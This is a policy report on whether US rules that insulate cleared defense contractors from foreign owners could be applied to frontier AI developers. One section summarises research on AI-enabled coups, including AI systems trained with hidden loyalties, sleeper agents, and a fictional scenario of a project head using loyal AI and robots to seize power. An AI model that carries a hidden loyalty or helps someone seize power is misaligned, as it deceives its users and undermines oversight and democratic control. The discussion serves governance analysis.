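# Why rules that insulate classified defense work from foreign owners may not fit frontier AI companies

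## How US law separates a defense contractor from its foreign owner

Private companies carry out part of the US government's secret work, from designing weapons to running military networks. Their staff therefore need access to classified information, which the government has formally designated as needing protection from unauthorized disclosure for national security reasons. Since 1993, the National Industrial Security Program has governed how companies get and protect this information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives, oversees the program's policy, and ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018) lists five agencies that apply it to companies. One of them is the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025), which leaves the daily work to its Defense Counterintelligence and Security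 Agency (DCSA).

Before a company can do classified work, it needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company may have access to classified information up to a certain level. Despite the name, the clearance covers the organization rather than a building. Employees also need personal clearances. A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance, either an agency or an already cleared contractor with classified work to give it. *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023) puts the check on that sponsorship at the start of the process.

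Foreigners may own companies that do classified defense work. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for contractors, states a policy of allowing foreign investment as far as national security permits. So the law leaves the owner in place and puts barriers between the owner and the classified information. This report uses "ownership insulation" to mean legal and organizational measures that let an owner keep its economic stake but remove some of its control or access.

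### The test for foreign ownership, control or influence

A US company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could either result in unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of a contract that requires such access. This test is in section 2004.34(a) of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, available in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the code. A foreign interest is a foreign government, a business organized under foreign law, or any person who is not a US citizen or national.

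The test counts power that comes from shares, contracts, indirect holdings or the ability to influence who sits on the board, even if the foreign interest could use that power but does not. The only harms it covers are those to classified information and classified contracts. A foreign parent's power to close a civilian product line or double its prices therefore does not matter unless using it could harm one of those two things.

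A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot get a clearance until it adopts measures that satisfy the government. If it already has a clearance, it may keep it while it negotiates in good faith, as long as nothing indicates that classified information is at risk. If the foreign influence comes from something other than ownership, the company can sometimes remove it by paying off a debt, rewriting a loan agreement, or finding more US customers.

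### Five measures, from a resolution to a trust

There are five standard measures for foreign ownership. All five are called "mitigation agreements," although the lightest is only a resolution by the company's own board. The table draws on the regulations and on DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, which compares the measures and gives the two examples with percentages.

| Measure | When the government uses it | What the owner keeps | What the owner loses |
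|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign holder has too few votes to put anyone on the board (a Briton with 10%) | Its shares and votes | Access to classified information; any post with influence over classified contracts |
| Security control agreement | The holder does not control the company but has a right to a board seat (a Danish company with 25%) | Its shares, votes and seat | Access to classified information; at least one outside director joins the board |
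| Special security agreement | The foreign owner effectively owns or controls the company | A minority of board seats and a direct voice in the business | A board majority; access to classified information |
| Proxy agreement | Same as above | Legal title, the economic stake, and approval of a few major decisions such as a merger | Its voting rights and its seats on the board |
| Voting trust | Same as above | The economic stake and the same approvals | Its voting rights, its board seats and legal title to the shares |

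The percentages are illustrations. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), the manual for officials who handle these cases, warns against treating any ownership threshold as a rule, and DCSA can reject whatever a company proposes. The order of the last two measures is also a bit arbitrary. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, ranks the proxy agreement as the most intrusive measure, while DCSA treats it and the voting trust as substantially identical except for who holds title to the shares.

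A proxy agreement restricts a foreign owner much more than a special security agreement does. Under a special security agreement, the owner still acts as an owner, with US directors watching. Under a proxy agreement, it gives its votes to at least three cleared US citizens, the proxy holders, who run the company as if the shares were theirs. DCSA's template, *Proxy Agreement With Respect to Capital Stock of (Company)*, lets the owner pick the first proxy holders, subject to DCSA's approval, but not suggest their successors. The remaining proxy holders nominate them, and the owner can veto the nominees, but after three vetoes in a row the third nominee takes the seat if DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals for reasonable cause. The owner can dismiss a proxy holder for gross negligence or willful misconduct, but needs DCSA's permission to dismiss one for breaching the agreement. Proxy holders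 must immediately report to DCSA any attempt by the owner to influence them outside the permitted channels.

The owner still has financial protection. The proxy holders cannot sell the business, merge it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy without the owner's written approval, and they must use their best efforts to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests. But the template defines "best efforts" as serving the US national interest first, and then the interests of the company and its shareholders where these do not conflict with the national interest.

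### Who watches, and what happens after a breach

All of these measures except the board resolution require the company's board to have a permanent government security committee. Its members are the outside directors (or the proxy holders or trustees) and any company officers on the board who hold clearances. The committee is responsible for the policies that protect classified information and for investigating breaches of them. The company's security officer advises the committee, and management needs the agreement of the committee's chair to appoint or replace that officer.

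The arrangement depends heavily on the people in those seats, and the eCFR text of the directive sets strict requirements for them. An outside director, proxy holder or trustee must be a US citizen living in the United States, with a clearance at the same level as the company's. They must also be completely disinterested, with no earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. Officials may also consider how many other boards a candidate sits on. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* describes these directors' job as serving the company's best interests in a way that is consistent with US national security.

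Each year the committee's chair sends DCSA a report, and DCSA meets with the committee to review it. The report must explain how the company is carrying out the agreement and disclose every act of noncompliance, including accidental ones. It also covers changes in security procedures, senior management and ownership. Companies under a proxy agreement report more, including their foreign creditors, their significant foreign sources of income, and the share of income from each classified contract.

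Every agreement must give the government remedies if the company breaks its terms or fails to protect classified information. DCSA can add restrictions or require a stronger measure. It can also invalidate the company's clearance, which stops the company from receiving new classified material or bidding for new classified contracts, and it can eventually revoke the clearance. This threat is severe for a company that depends on classified work but much weaker for one that could do without it, and the program has little else as forceful.

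### An invented purchase, step by step

Suppose that Harrow Signal, an imaginary Ohio company, makes radar parts for the Air Force and has a Top Secret facility clearance. Lindqvist, an imaginary Swedish engineering group, wants to buy all of Harrow's shares.

Harrow has to notify DCSA when the negotiations begin. Under the eCFR text of the operating manual, the notice identifies the buyer and the type of transaction and includes a plan for dealing with the FOCI that the sale would create. Harrow also submits the purchase and loan agreements and its bylaws, and updates its standard questionnaire on foreign interests. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury that reviews foreign investments for security risks, may examine the purchase too. The two reviews run in parallel, with separate legal authority and deadlines. If Harrow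 and DCSA cannot agree on the plan, DCSA may recommend a full CFIUS investigation.

DCSA then weighs together any record of espionage against US targets, the sensitivity of the information Harrow has, the security agreements between Sweden and the United States, and any government stake in Lindqvist. It asks other agencies for counterintelligence assessments of every business in the chain of ownership. DCSA may refuse a clearance at this point if it cannot identify a foreign holder of five percent or more.

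Lindqvist plainly meets the test because it could elect Harrow's whole board, though it is not opaque. This rules out the two lightest measures. Lindqvist wants its own people on the board because it hopes to sell Harrow's civilian radar in Europe, so the plan proposes a special security agreement. Under the Defense Department manual, which still uses DCSA's former name, the Defense Security Service, DCSA gives Harrow a written response within 30 days. The agencies whose contracts are at stake normally have 30 days to object.

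A special security agreement lets Harrow's foreign owner keep a voice on the board, but it adds a step. Because Harrow handles Top Secret material, DCSA must first determine that this access is consistent with US national security interests. For certain intelligence, nuclear and cryptographic information, the agency in charge of that information would also have to concur. A proxy agreement would have avoided this step. When ISOO consulted on its 2018 revision, the commenters, mostly companies, trade associations and law firms, strongly recommended abolishing these determinations. ISOO kept them but shortened the process by letting the security agency make the determination and decide the clearance at the same time.

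If the sale closes before an acceptable agreement is in place, DCSA invalidates Harrow's clearance until it has an acceptable plan and interim safeguards. To avoid this, Harrow and Lindqvist delay the closing.

The new board has seven seats. Three go to outside directors whom DCSA has approved, two to Harrow executives with clearances, and two to Lindqvist's representatives, who have no clearances. These numbers are within the range DCSA describes as typical and meet the rule that outside directors must outnumber the owner's. Harrow then writes the supplements to the agreement. One plan separates its networks and email servers from Lindqvist's, another controls what foreign employees and visitors may see, and a third covers any services the two companies want to share. The agreement is not final until DCSA has approved the supplements it requires, after which the parties sign. Lindqvist collects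 the profits, and its two directors debate strategy at board meetings but stay out of anything classified.

A company new to classified work would go through much the same sequence, but would start with a sponsor and a first application. DCSA's *Mitigation Process* says that within 30 days of receiving the company's complete documents, the agency will tell it whether it needs mitigation.

### Why the arrangement appeals to people worried about AI companies

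A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. A trained model consists of model weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some people fear that such a company could be captured, meaning that a founder, an investor, an official or a small group might gain control over its decisions and use its models for their own ends. A "controller" is any person or body able to decide what a company does, whether through votes, board appointments, office or contract.

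Ownership insulation is a middle course between two familiar answers to this fear, which are to trust the company's own board or to take the company away from its owners. Lindqvist gave up no shares or dividends, and even an owner under a proxy agreement can block a sale or a merger. The regime separates profit from control without expropriation, which is probably the strongest reason to consider it. Another advantage is that the FOCI test looks at power that someone could use, so officials do not have to prove that a controller means harm or wait until the harm is done. Legislators could also build on templates and procedures that are already in use.

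But part of this appeal depends on consent. A foreign owner accepts outside directors so that the company can have classified contracts, and it can refuse them by giving up that business. If the government imposed the same terms on an owner who had asked it for nothing, the claim that nobody is losing property would be harder to defend.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply these rules to AI companies, so the comparison is untested, and there are five reasons to doubt it. First, the rules apply to a company only when it needs access to classified information, and a developer can train and sell a very capable model without any. Second, the rules are designed to limit foreign control, while the people who control the leading US developers are mostly American. Third, Harrow could keep its secrets in a separate part of the business, whereas a developer's model weights are both its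 main product and the thing a controller could misuse. Fourth, frontier developers are very large businesses, perhaps too large for three outside directors and one agency to oversee. Fifth, their models change within months, while the standard review of a mitigation agreement happens once a year.

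## Legal texts: the rules start with a classified contract

The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) have a trigger, a fact that brings a company under them. That trigger is access to classified information, which companies usually get through a contract. Harrow Signal, the imaginary radar maker, came under the rules because of its secret work for the Air Force, and it accepted them to keep that work.

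Calder, an imaginary AI developer in California, sells its models to banks, hospitals and the public. It has no government customers, and its American founder holds most of the votes. If some officials worried about what the founder might do with the next model and asked DCSA to insulate the company from her, DCSA would lack jurisdiction, a sponsor, a defined thing to protect and any leverage, and supplying one of these would not supply the others.

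### What is missing at each step

DCSA would first need authority over Calder. The operating manual in the eCFR applies to companies that the US government or a foreign government has given access to classified information. It counts a license, a grant or a bid as a classified contract if it requires such access. It also covers classified information that an agency shares outside any contract. The rules can therefore apply without a classified contract, but Calder has no classified information.

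Calder could not volunteer either, because it has no sponsor. An agency or cleared contractor may sponsor a company only when the work requires access to classified information. A founder who wanted government-approved directors on her board, perhaps to reassure her customers, could not request them under these rules. The manual also forbids companies to use a clearance in their advertising.

Even if Congress gave DCSA authority over Calder, officials would still have to decide what to protect. Harrow's plans for its networks and visitors could restrict access to classified material because the government had already identified that material. Nobody has identified what to protect at Calder. Officials could choose the model weights, but the manual would not help them answer questions such as who needs access to the weights, or what counts as misuse when the founder is running her own company's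 product.

Calder has no clearance, so the threat of losing one would not affect it. Even a cleared company can ask DCSA to end its clearance if it no longer wants to follow the rules.

Calder is a convenient example because it has no government customers. The missing contract is perhaps the easiest of the five differences to overcome in a particular case, since a developer that took on classified work would give DCSA a sponsor, something to protect and some leverage. But the authority that comes with a contract is narrow. DCSA processes a parent company and its subsidiary separately, so Calder could set up a small cleared subsidiary for government work and leave the rest of the business outside, unless DCSA decided that the parent needed a clearance too. The manual lists separating the classified part of a business from the rest as a remedy for some kinds of foreign influence. The government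 would then have a well-protected copy of the model, but the founder would still control the original.

### No right to a clearance

The government can set strict terms for classified work because nobody is entitled to do such work. The usual authority for this is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision available on FindLaw.

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a naval facility in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance. It cited convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his job application, and his own statements about past drinking problems. Every job at the facility was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. The Supreme Court held, by five votes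 to three, that the board could not examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, whether Egan had received the procedure he was due, and whether the Navy could have moved him to a nonsensitive job.

Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion called it obvious that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance." He described a clearance as a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, perhaps under pressure from others. Officials may refuse one for reasons unrelated to the person's conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country, and if they err, they should err toward refusal. FOCI review is predictive in the same way.

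The scope of *Egan* is disputed. The case concerned one employee and the powers of one review board, so applying it to a company's clearance means arguing by analogy. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a report for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) objected that executive officials cite the case to support broad and even unchecked presidential powers, although it began as a question about what Congress had intended. *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), notes that many have read *Egan* as barring courts from reviewing the merits of a clearance decision, but that it was unclear whether a court could still hear a claim of unconstitutional discrimination.

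None of these readings would help officials much with Calder. When DCSA refuses a clearance, it withholds something the company never owned, but Calder's founder already owns her shares and votes, and Calder already owns its models. Officials would need a statute to take control of those votes, and would probably have to defend it against a claim that the government was taking property without compensation. A court would have little reason to extend the deference shown in *Egan*, which is about access to the government's own secrets.

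### Why officials cannot classify a private model

If the trouble is that Calder has nothing classified, one might think that officials could simply classify its model. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the general rules for classification, stands in the way. Section 1.1 has four conditions, and information must meet all of them:

- An official with classification authority makes the decision.
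- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A frontier model could plausibly meet three of these conditions. The listed subjects include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. If a model were very good at finding flaws in software, an official could easily describe the damage. But Calder built its model with its own money for its own customers, so the model fails the condition about government ownership or control. That condition has no exception for very dangerous private information.

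Under the order, a contractor, licensee or grantee that originates information it believes needs classification must protect that information and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. The contractors' manual limits when the agency can classify information that a contractor developed outside a classified contract. According to the eCFR text, the information must incorporate classified material to which the contractor already had access. The government must also own the information at least in part, control it, or have produced or commissioned it. Calder would fail both requirements.

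The government could get around this by commissioning a model from Calder, which would then be produced for the government, or by buying the weights outright. If Calder trained a special version on secret documents for an agency, officials could probably classify that version too. Calder would have to agree to any of these, and classifying the special version would leave the ordinary model it was built from unclassified.

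A more aggressive argument would rest on the word "control." If Congress passed a law giving officials power over who may use Calder's model, the model might then count as under government control, and officials could classify it. But passing that law would be the difficult part, and classification would then add little except a serious commercial problem. Only cleared people who needed the model for government work could use it, so Calder could no longer sell it to customers such as hospitals.

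### Two laws that do reach private secrets

Congress has gone further than the executive order in at least two areas, the older of which is nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act has a category called Restricted Data, which the eCFR manual defines as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. The category applies no matter who produced the data, and the Energy Department may classify Restricted Data that a private person generated. Lawyers often call such information "born secret."

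The government tested this power in *United States v. Progressive* in 1979. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to silence a private author in this way, so the case is a weak precedent for either side.

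A model that could give detailed instructions for a nuclear weapon might come under the Atomic Energy Act, at least for that content. Congress could also copy the Act's method and define a category of restricted AI information by its subject, regardless of who made it. This would solve the problem with Executive Order 13526, but it would reopen the question that *Progressive* left unanswered, this time for a large commercial industry. A secrecy category also controls only who may receive information, so Calder's founder would keep her votes and her power to appoint the board.

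The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower and does not restrict who owns the inventor's company. It lets the head of the patent office withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security. This applies even if the government has no property interest in the invention. But the process begins with a patent application, so a developer can avoid it by not filing one and protecting its model weights as a trade secret instead.

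The Act also lets an inventor, who had only asked for a patent, claim compensation for the damage that a secrecy order causes. The foreign owner of a cleared company gets classified contracts instead of compensation. Calder's founder would be in a position much more like the inventor's.

### Other possible triggers

If classified work is the wrong trigger for AI developers, a legislature could consider four others that already exist in some form. On May 7, 2026, the Defense Department proposed a rule for its larger contractors (Federal Register, 2026). CFIUS reviews foreign investments. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set a threshold for AI models' cyber capability (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Some proposals for AI regulation sort companies by size.

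| Trigger | What sets it off | Whom it misses | Does it reach ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed defense contracting rule | A defense contract or subcontract above $5 million | Companies without one, and most sellers of commercial products | Yes, but almost certainly only foreign ownership |
| CFIUS review | A foreign person's purchase of, or investment in, a US business | American controllers, and foreign ones who make no new deal | Yes, foreign ownership only |
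| Capability threshold | A model's skill at cyber operations | Developers that do not volunteer, and models that are dangerous in other ways | No |
| Size threshold | A company's spending or revenue | Small companies with powerful models | Only if the law adds a duty about owners |

#### Large defense contracts

Congress has already extended FOCI review beyond classified work. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 requires larger defense contractors to disclose their owners and address foreign influence even if they never handle classified information. The rule proposed in May 2026 would implement this requirement. The public could comment until July 6, and the law firm Covington expected a final rule later in the year, according to its summary, *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026).

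The proposal widens the FOCI test for companies without a clearance. The test covers cases where a foreign interest could direct the company in a way that might create a risk to national security, compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes," or harm the company's performance of the contract. The Defense Department explained that foreign adversaries had used their stakes in uncleared contractors to get access to sensitive unclassified information and technology. Officials can therefore apply FOCI review where nothing is classified, so the lack of a classified asset is a less fundamental obstacle than Calder's case suggests.

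A bidder would send DCSA the same questionnaire on foreign interests that Harrow completed. Butzel's *Analyzing DoD’s Proposal to Require Extensive FOCI Disclosures and Mitigation Measures* (2026), another law firm's commentary, notes that many prospective contractors would have to make the disclosures now required of companies seeking clearances. Contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a contract above $5 million unless a government database listed the company as eligible. If officials found a risk that could be reduced, the company would have to agree to their measures when it won the contract and carry them out within 90 days. The same conditions would apply to subcontracts above $5 million.

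The Defense Department estimated that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, a figure based mostly on assumptions. Officials found that an average of 3,774 entities a year had received awards above $5 million, then multiplied that number by an assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each entity. They left out purely commercial purchases because they could not tell how many of those the rule would cover.

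Commercial purchases matter most for AI. If Calder sold the Defense Department the same model that it sells to banks, the model would probably count as a commercial product or service. The proposal exempts such purchases unless a senior official determines that the contract involves a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The department had not yet chosen the official when it published the proposal. The Council of Defense and Space Industry Associations (CODSIA, 2026), which speaks for eight trade associations, objected that the proposal does not define "sensitive data, systems, or processes" and worried that officials would read the phrase broadly and inconsistently. It wanted them to tie each decision to the risks of the particular contract.

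A frontier model that runs inside military systems would be a natural candidate for such a decision. The department's reasoning supports this, because it argued that ownership risk comes from who owns the company and not necessarily from what it sells. A single official could therefore remove much of the commercial exemption for AI developers with contracts above $5 million, without a new law.

The proposal might also reach American owners, though that reading is a stretch. In several places it refers to risk from "FOCI or beneficial ownership." A beneficial owner is, roughly, the person who really owns or controls a company, whatever names appear on the paperwork. Under the proposed contract terms, a bidder must either present no risk of either kind or agree to reduce it. Read literally, this could cover an American founder who poses a risk. But the department described the threat as coming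 from foreign adversaries, and the statutory duty to reduce risk concerns foreign influence. Even CODSIA, whose members know the system well, asked the department to clarify what beneficial ownership and FOCI would mean for companies new to the requirements.

Even on the broad reading, the trigger would be a contract. The database check, which CODSIA called an "acquisition gate," would be a serious matter for a company that depends on defense work, but Calder could avoid it by not bidding.

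#### Foreign investment

CFIUS's authority does not depend on a government contract. According to the summary of its powers in the eCFR manual, it reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business, along with certain smaller investments and some real estate transactions. Of the existing powers discussed here, this one affects ownership most directly, because the committee can require changes to a deal and the president can block it.

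If a foreign investment fund wanted a stake in Calder, CFIUS might look at the fund's board seat or its access to technology, but it would not target the founder's votes. She could also tighten her hold on the company without triggering a review, for example by giving her shares more votes or replacing directors who disagreed with her. CFIUS would cover one route to capture, in which a foreign investor buys influence over the company.

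#### What a model can do

The trigger in the June 2026 executive order, a model's cyber capabilities, is much closer to what people fear about AI. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials. Agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could ask whether a model under development qualifies. Developers could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

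The framework is voluntary, and Section 3(c) bars reading Section 3 as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order imposes no conditions on owners, boards or voting rights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging route for attacks, which helps explain why its threshold measures only cyber capability. A model excellent at persuasion or surveillance but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, even though a founder seeking power might prefer such a model.

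Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight of AI development. A later law could use the threshold to trigger ownership rules, but it would need to specify how a finding about a model leads to duties for the people who control the company, and what happens if the founder moves the model to another company.

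The order might also bring a developer into the clearance system by accident. Agencies are supposed to share their assessments with developers as appropriate, and the results of a classified test may themselves be classified. To read its own results, Calder might need cleared employees and perhaps a facility clearance, which would come with FOCI review. An agency would then have a reason to sponsor the company, and DCSA would have jurisdiction. But DCSA would be protecting the government's test results. The model would be no more classified than before, and an American founder would still not be a foreign interest.

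#### The size of the company

A legislature could regulate companies above a certain size instead of testing models. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a proposal to regulate AI developers as entities, with spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Illinois SB 315 also uses a size threshold.

This approach has advantages over the other triggers. Calder could not avoid the rules by turning down a contract or staying out of a voluntary program. Officials could usually check the company's spending or revenue in its accounts, and they would not have to do so again for every new model. But size is only a rough guide to danger. A small company might obtain a very capable model cheaply, or acquire another company's weights, and remain below the threshold, while a large company might spend heavily on AI that poses little risk. A founder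 could also stay below the threshold by splitting her business into smaller companies, unless the law counted them together.

A size threshold covers American-controlled companies, which CFIUS cannot, but it only determines which companies a law applies to. To insulate those companies from their owners, the law would also have to impose a duty, such as reserving board seats for outside directors or limiting what a controlling shareholder may order employees to do with the model weights. The legislature would have to define what those directors were protecting and set a penalty, such as fines or a ban on sales, because the government would have no security clearance to withdraw.

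## Threat models: when the controller is a citizen rather than a foreign parent

Suppose Congress had solved the trigger problem and given officials authority over Calder, the imaginary California AI developer. To restrain its American founder, who holds most of the votes, the officials choose a proxy agreement, which would hand those votes to approved proxy holders. But the people who drafted that agreement had a foreign parent in mind, not someone like Calder's founder.

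### The danger that FOCI rules address

The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) address owners abroad. For example, Leonardo DRS is a Virginia-based company that makes radars, lasers and electronic warfare systems. A US holding company of the Italian defense group Leonardo owns about 72 percent of its voting shares, and Italy's economy ministry owns about 30 percent of Leonardo. Under a proxy agreement entered into on March 1, 2025, at least five proxy holders exercise the Italian group's votes (Leonardo DRS 2025). This safeguard makes sense even if Italy isn't hostile, because the Italian government could pressure Leonardo to pressure its subsidiary, putting American secrets or contracts at risk.

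The remedy depends on trusting Americans, especially those whom the government has investigated. In DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, each proxy holder acknowledges that the government "is placing its reliance upon them as United States citizens" to act independently of the owner. Managers who need clearances must also be US citizens living in the United States, according to DCSA's summary of the agreements. Officials therefore take citizenship and a clearance as evidence of loyalty. This evidence is imperfect, since cleared Americans have spied for other countries, but it is reasonable when the worry is a foreign parent.

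The remedy also depends on trusting the government. The Defense Department makes the final decision on what the agreement means, and the template gives no role to Congress or the courts. This makes sense for Leonardo DRS, because the secrets belong to the government.

The rules also address disloyal Americans. Under the operating manual in the eCFR, a cleared contractor must run a program to detect insider threats and must report attempts by anyone, of any nationality, to get unauthorized access to its cleared facility. But these duties are mainly about people who obtain or leak information without permission. Calder's founder has permission to see everything her company makes, and the concern is what she might do with it.

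### Suspects who are already in charge

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The report examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy. Its main concern is the leaders of AI developers, heads of state, and military officials, rather than foreign owners.

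Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation. Forethought identifies three ways this could make a coup easier.

One threat model is an AI workforce openly loyal to a leader. Forethought imagines a developer that trains AI systems to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but management persuades everyone that these would hurt productivity. The systems would then follow legal but dangerous instructions, such as to tamper with the next model.

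That tampering could produce another risk factor, a hidden loyalty, in which a system appears to serve its users or the public while secretly advancing one person's interests. A chief executive who had replaced her staff with obedient AI systems could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. The military might eventually buy systems descended from the compromised ones. By April 2025, researchers had built AI "sleeper agents" that conceal their goals, although Forethought described the deception possible at that time as basic and easy to discover.

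The remaining factor is exclusive access: a few people might keep the best systems for hacking, political strategy or weapons design to themselves. Forethought expects that developers will restrict their most dangerous models, for good reasons, but that chief executives could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity or legal liability. Heads of state could demand it by citing national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either.

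The evidence for these scenarios is mostly reasoning about incentives. They require AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks useful for seizing power, which was far beyond the systems available when Forethought published. The two loyalty problems also require governments or militaries to deploy AI widely. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups have been rare in mature democracies. A reader who doubts the more dramatic scenarios can still accept the narrower claim that matters here, that the people best placed to misuse a frontier model are those who already run the company or the government.

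Control of an AI project may have little to do with ownership. In one fictional scenario, the US government centralizes AI development in a single project and appoints Dr. Nathan Reeves to lead it. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and he has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system, including the military's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. Reeves presumably holds every clearance the government can give, and he doesn't need to own any shares to do this.

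### Calder's founder under a proxy agreement

Calder's founder is also its chief executive, as Mark Zuckerberg is at Meta, where he holds most of the votes. Suppose officials delete the word "foreign" throughout DCSA's template and require her to sign it.

The founder's votes pass to three proxy holders, who join the board and can appoint or remove the other directors as they see fit. Before, a director who ordered an audit of how she used Calder's models could expect to lose his seat. Now she can't remove a director for ordering one, and the board has the power to replace her.

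The founder still has some power over the company's assets. She can veto a sale of the business or its capital assets, and section 7.04 of the template obliges the proxy holders to take the steps needed to approve such a sale if she requests it in writing. Read literally, this clause would let her tell them to sell the model weights to another of her companies, provided she notified DCSA first and the sale was legal. The clause is fairly harmless when the owner is a foreign parent, because a buyer needs its own clearance to receive anything classified, but that requirement doesn't protect an unclassified model.

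Much of the template regulates contact between the company and an owner based elsewhere. A proxy holder must approve in advance each business visit by the owner's representatives. Visits of more than 30 consecutive business days, or more than 200 days in a year, also need permission from a DCSA official. The company and the owner may not share premises, and a DCSA-approved plan governs their calls and emails. The proxy holders meet the owner once a year, or more often if they all agree, and DCSA approves the agenda.

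These terms are absurd when applied to a founder who runs the company. She would need approval to come to work, and by mid-February she would need it from DCSA. To let her do her job, officials would have to exempt her as chief executive, and she would then keep her office, passwords, authority over staff and access to unreleased models. The agreement would therefore either remove her from her job or leave her daily access almost unchanged. Leonardo DRS avoids this problem because its owner and its chief executive are different people. Its proxy holders select the chief executive by majority vote from candidates the parent's US holding company proposes.

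The ordinary rules for cleared companies would increase the founder's access. The manual in the eCFR requires a company's senior management official, usually the chief executive, to stay fully informed about its classified operations and forbids that person to delegate accountability for running the facility. A formal board resolution can exclude a majority owner from classified matters, but only if she holds no position from which she could harm classified contracts, and a chief executive plainly holds such a position. As senior management official, the founder would also appoint the person who runs the insider threat program, and under the proxy agreement she would sign the annual compliance report together with the chair of the security committee.

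Officials could make her resign as chief executive. The template would then fit her about as well as it fits a Swedish parent. But her successor would inherit her access, and if Forethought is right, anyone in that job poses the same danger.

Nobody at Calder would fail the citizenship test. The founder is an American, and so are the proxy holders, the security officer and probably most of the executives. A clearance investigation would tell officials more, because investigators ask about allegiance, and support for overthrowing the government by force would count heavily against an applicant. But most of their questions, about debts, drugs, crimes and foreign relatives, are meant to find people who might leak secrets. An ambitious executive with sound finances and no foreign ties should pass easily.

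Proxy holders must be disinterested, so the template excludes anyone with a previous contractual, financial or employment relationship with the company. Calder sells its models to the public, so this rule would exclude every paying customer unless the drafters changed it. It would also exclude many people who understand frontier models, since they have often worked for, advised or taken research money from the few companies that build them.

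The test checks only for ties to the owner, so it would admit some people who are far from neutral, such as a candidate who holds shares in a competitor of Calder's or owes his career to the president. This is good enough when the owner is the only suspect. A version for AI developers would also have to screen for ties to rivals, large customers and serving officials, which might leave very few candidates with the necessary knowledge.

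The proxy holders may not take direction from the founder on any matter before the board. They answer to DCSA, and their first duty is to the US national interest, which the template does not define. If they are unsure whether the agreement allows something, they refer the question to DCSA, and the Defense Department decides.

### When the overseer is a suspect

DCSA's staff answer to the secretary of defense and ultimately to the president. Two of the three groups that worry Forethought are therefore above DCSA, Calder's proposed guardian, in the chain of command. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president and a few senior officials keep the most powerful hacking systems for themselves. When the legislature opposes him, the president uses these systems to hack the military's AI-controlled robots, disabling some and using the rest to impose martial law. Making DCSA the overseer of AI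 developers would give such a president another way into the companies.

The template does give proxy holders some independence from officials. DCSA can approve or reject a nominee but does not choose one, and no clause lets it dismiss a proxy holder who displeases it. The company pays the proxy holders on terms they negotiate with the owner, and those terms cannot change while they serve.

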